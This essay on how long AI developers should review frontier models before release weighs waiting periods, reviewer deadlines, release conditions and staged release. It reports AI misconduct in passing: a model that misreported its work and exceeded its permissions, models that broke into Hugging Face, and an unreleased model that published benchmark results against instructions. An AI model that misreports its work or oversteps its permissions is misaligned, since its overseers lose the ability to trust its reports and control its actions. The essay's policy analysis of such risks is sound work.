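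A wait could also slow AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports results from a simulation of accelerating AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the simulation, waiting 60 days before using each new AI model for research delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and waiting 14 days delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can yet test.

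In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research to be about as good as a wait, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more lasting effects.

### A deadline for the reviewer

A deadline limits the harm from delay, but it can make reviewers approve things they would otherwise have questioned. The most direct evidence comes from drug approval in the United States. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide most applications within a target time, now about ten months for ordinary applications and six for priority ones.

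Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that FDA decisions bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Their odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning label were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The intervals are wide because few drugs have such serious problems.

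FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the same journal. Another possible explanation for the result is that drugs with difficult safety questions take longest to review, so the drugs approved near the deadline are riskier to begin with. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut into the last stage of deliberation.

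*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more reported side effects, including deaths. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, because how hard a drug is to review has little to do with the date of a holiday. Regulators may still leave some kinds of application until the end of the year, so deadlines may not explain all of the difference.

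Deadlines probably harm AI release reviews more than drug reviews. The FDA has months and can miss a target date, whereas an outside tester with a few days usually has no say in the launch date. Under the American executive order's 30-day limit, the developer can go ahead even if the testers haven't finished. A deadline would do less damage if an unfinished review led to a limited release instead.

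### Waiting until the model meets a condition

A developer can also wait until the model or its protections meet a required standard, so that the length of the wait depends on the evidence. The standard can be a number, for example no serious faults in 3,000 randomly chosen outputs.

Repeated attempts weaken a rule that a model must pass a test before release. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tests five slightly changed versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The developer needs fresh test material for each attempt and a stricter standard as the attempts add up.

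OpenAI applied a condition of this kind to GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing it as a number. It had planned to release the model in October, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On 28 September it announced that it would not, because the model sometimes misreported its work and exceeded its permissions. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist with hard tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models.

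News reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay. InfoCity reported that OpenAI will not release this version but expects to train its base further and use it for later GPT-6 models. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, in a separate decision that did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

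A condition's weakness is that the developer usually sets it, judges it and can change it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends loose early commitments, arguing that companies can only learn which conditions work by trying them. He suggests that critics should look less at how rigorous a commitment is and more at how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it listed as open. By that standard, changing a condition is acceptable, but OpenAI's clause allows a change for a reason unrelated to what it has learned about the risk.

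### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 contained several measures, although it led to headlines about a six-week delay. Scripps News lists the first three in the table separately.

| Measure | What it delays | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The first stage of training for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Decided; Anthropic may extend it |
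| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters that detect misuse are good enough | Decided; no end date |
| Research wait | Use of a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days | Trial |
| Wait required by law | The same use, at all frontier developers | 60 to 90 days | Proposal to lawmakers |

Only the release pause delays a finished model's release to the public. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, when there is no model to review yet, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported it as a delay to public release. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that the misuse filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model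 further and improved its monitoring.

The pretraining delay was not a response to a particular incident, according to the WPXI report. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches notes that the company's October filing to go public had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. It adds that nobody outside the company can check the original date or decide when the work is good enough.

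The 14-day wait is a quarter as long as the shortest wait in the legal proposal, and it does not apply to research on alignment, security and safety. Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in those categories. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei describes the longer wait as a "control rod" for a process in which AI helps to build better AI.

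### What rivals do during the wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but not stopping, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days is right, a 60-day wait that only American companies observed would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. It would also fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain from slowing down.

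Amodei also says that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. Some American politicians want to go much further. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

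Competition affects the stopping rule by changing the daily cost of waiting. Much of what a developer loses by waiting is its position relative to rivals, and it loses less if they have to wait too. Halving the daily cost in the example lengthens the best wait from 17 days to 24. A rule that applies to all developers can therefore make a long review worthwhile for those that would not choose one alone.

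*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain research, and other developers should be told of the failure and pause related work. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. This would stop rivals from overtaking a developer that reports a problem, if all developers join and report honestly.

### Reviewing before the final checkpoint

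The stopping rule assumes that the model does no harm during review, which is false if the company is already using it internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that, even before release, staff could misuse a model, thieves could steal its weights, and the model could act against its developer's intentions. METR therefore wants tests earlier in development and forecasts of a model's abilities before training begins.

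Events in July 2026 supported this argument. The models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI also disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew that model from internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, however long the testers had.

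A long wait before public release may make matters worse if the developer keeps using the model internally. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down as well, because the company would otherwise have a stronger model than anyone outside could examine. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes that developers use only publicly released models for their research. A company that held a model back could then not use it for research either, which would give it a reason to fix problems quickly but also a reason to release too soon.

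OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Apollo's new work at OpenAI also starts earlier. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. In the new work, a team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether models tried to do so during internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

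Earlier review can shorten the final review but can't replace it, because later training can introduce new faults. In the example, if earlier work cuts the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 5%, the best wait falls from 17 days to 9.

### Releasing in stages

Some faults appear only when many people use a model in ways that testers didn't think of. The Centre for Future Generations uses this point to argue for rules that apply before development, but others use it to argue for early release. If reviewers could never find four in ten of the serious faults in the example, the best wait would be about 11 days, and a 6.2% chance of a serious fault would remain. About two thirds of that risk would come from faults that more testing could not reveal.

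A staged release gives the model to a small group first, so that people put it to real use while any harm is limited. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model, which it didn't intend to release generally, and gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers' models gained the same hacking skills.

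Staging can help a developer find faults faster and reduce the cost of delay. Suppose that use by partners halves the time needed to find a fault to five days, and that their payments halve the daily cost of delay to 1. The threshold for general release then falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the model reaches it after about 15 clean days instead of 17. The wait is much cheaper and leaves a quarter as much risk. The calculation leaves out any harm to the partners, or to other people if the model acts outside the partners' systems.

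A small group is also likely to miss rare faults. If 50 partners each run 200 sessions a day for 30 days, a fault that occurs once in a million sessions has about a 26% chance of appearing. Choosing trustworthy partners reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't stop an agent from exceeding its permissions while working for an honest user.

A staged release also has to be reversible. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the government be able to block or reverse a dangerous model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the loss in the stopping rule is larger and the case for a longer review is stronger.
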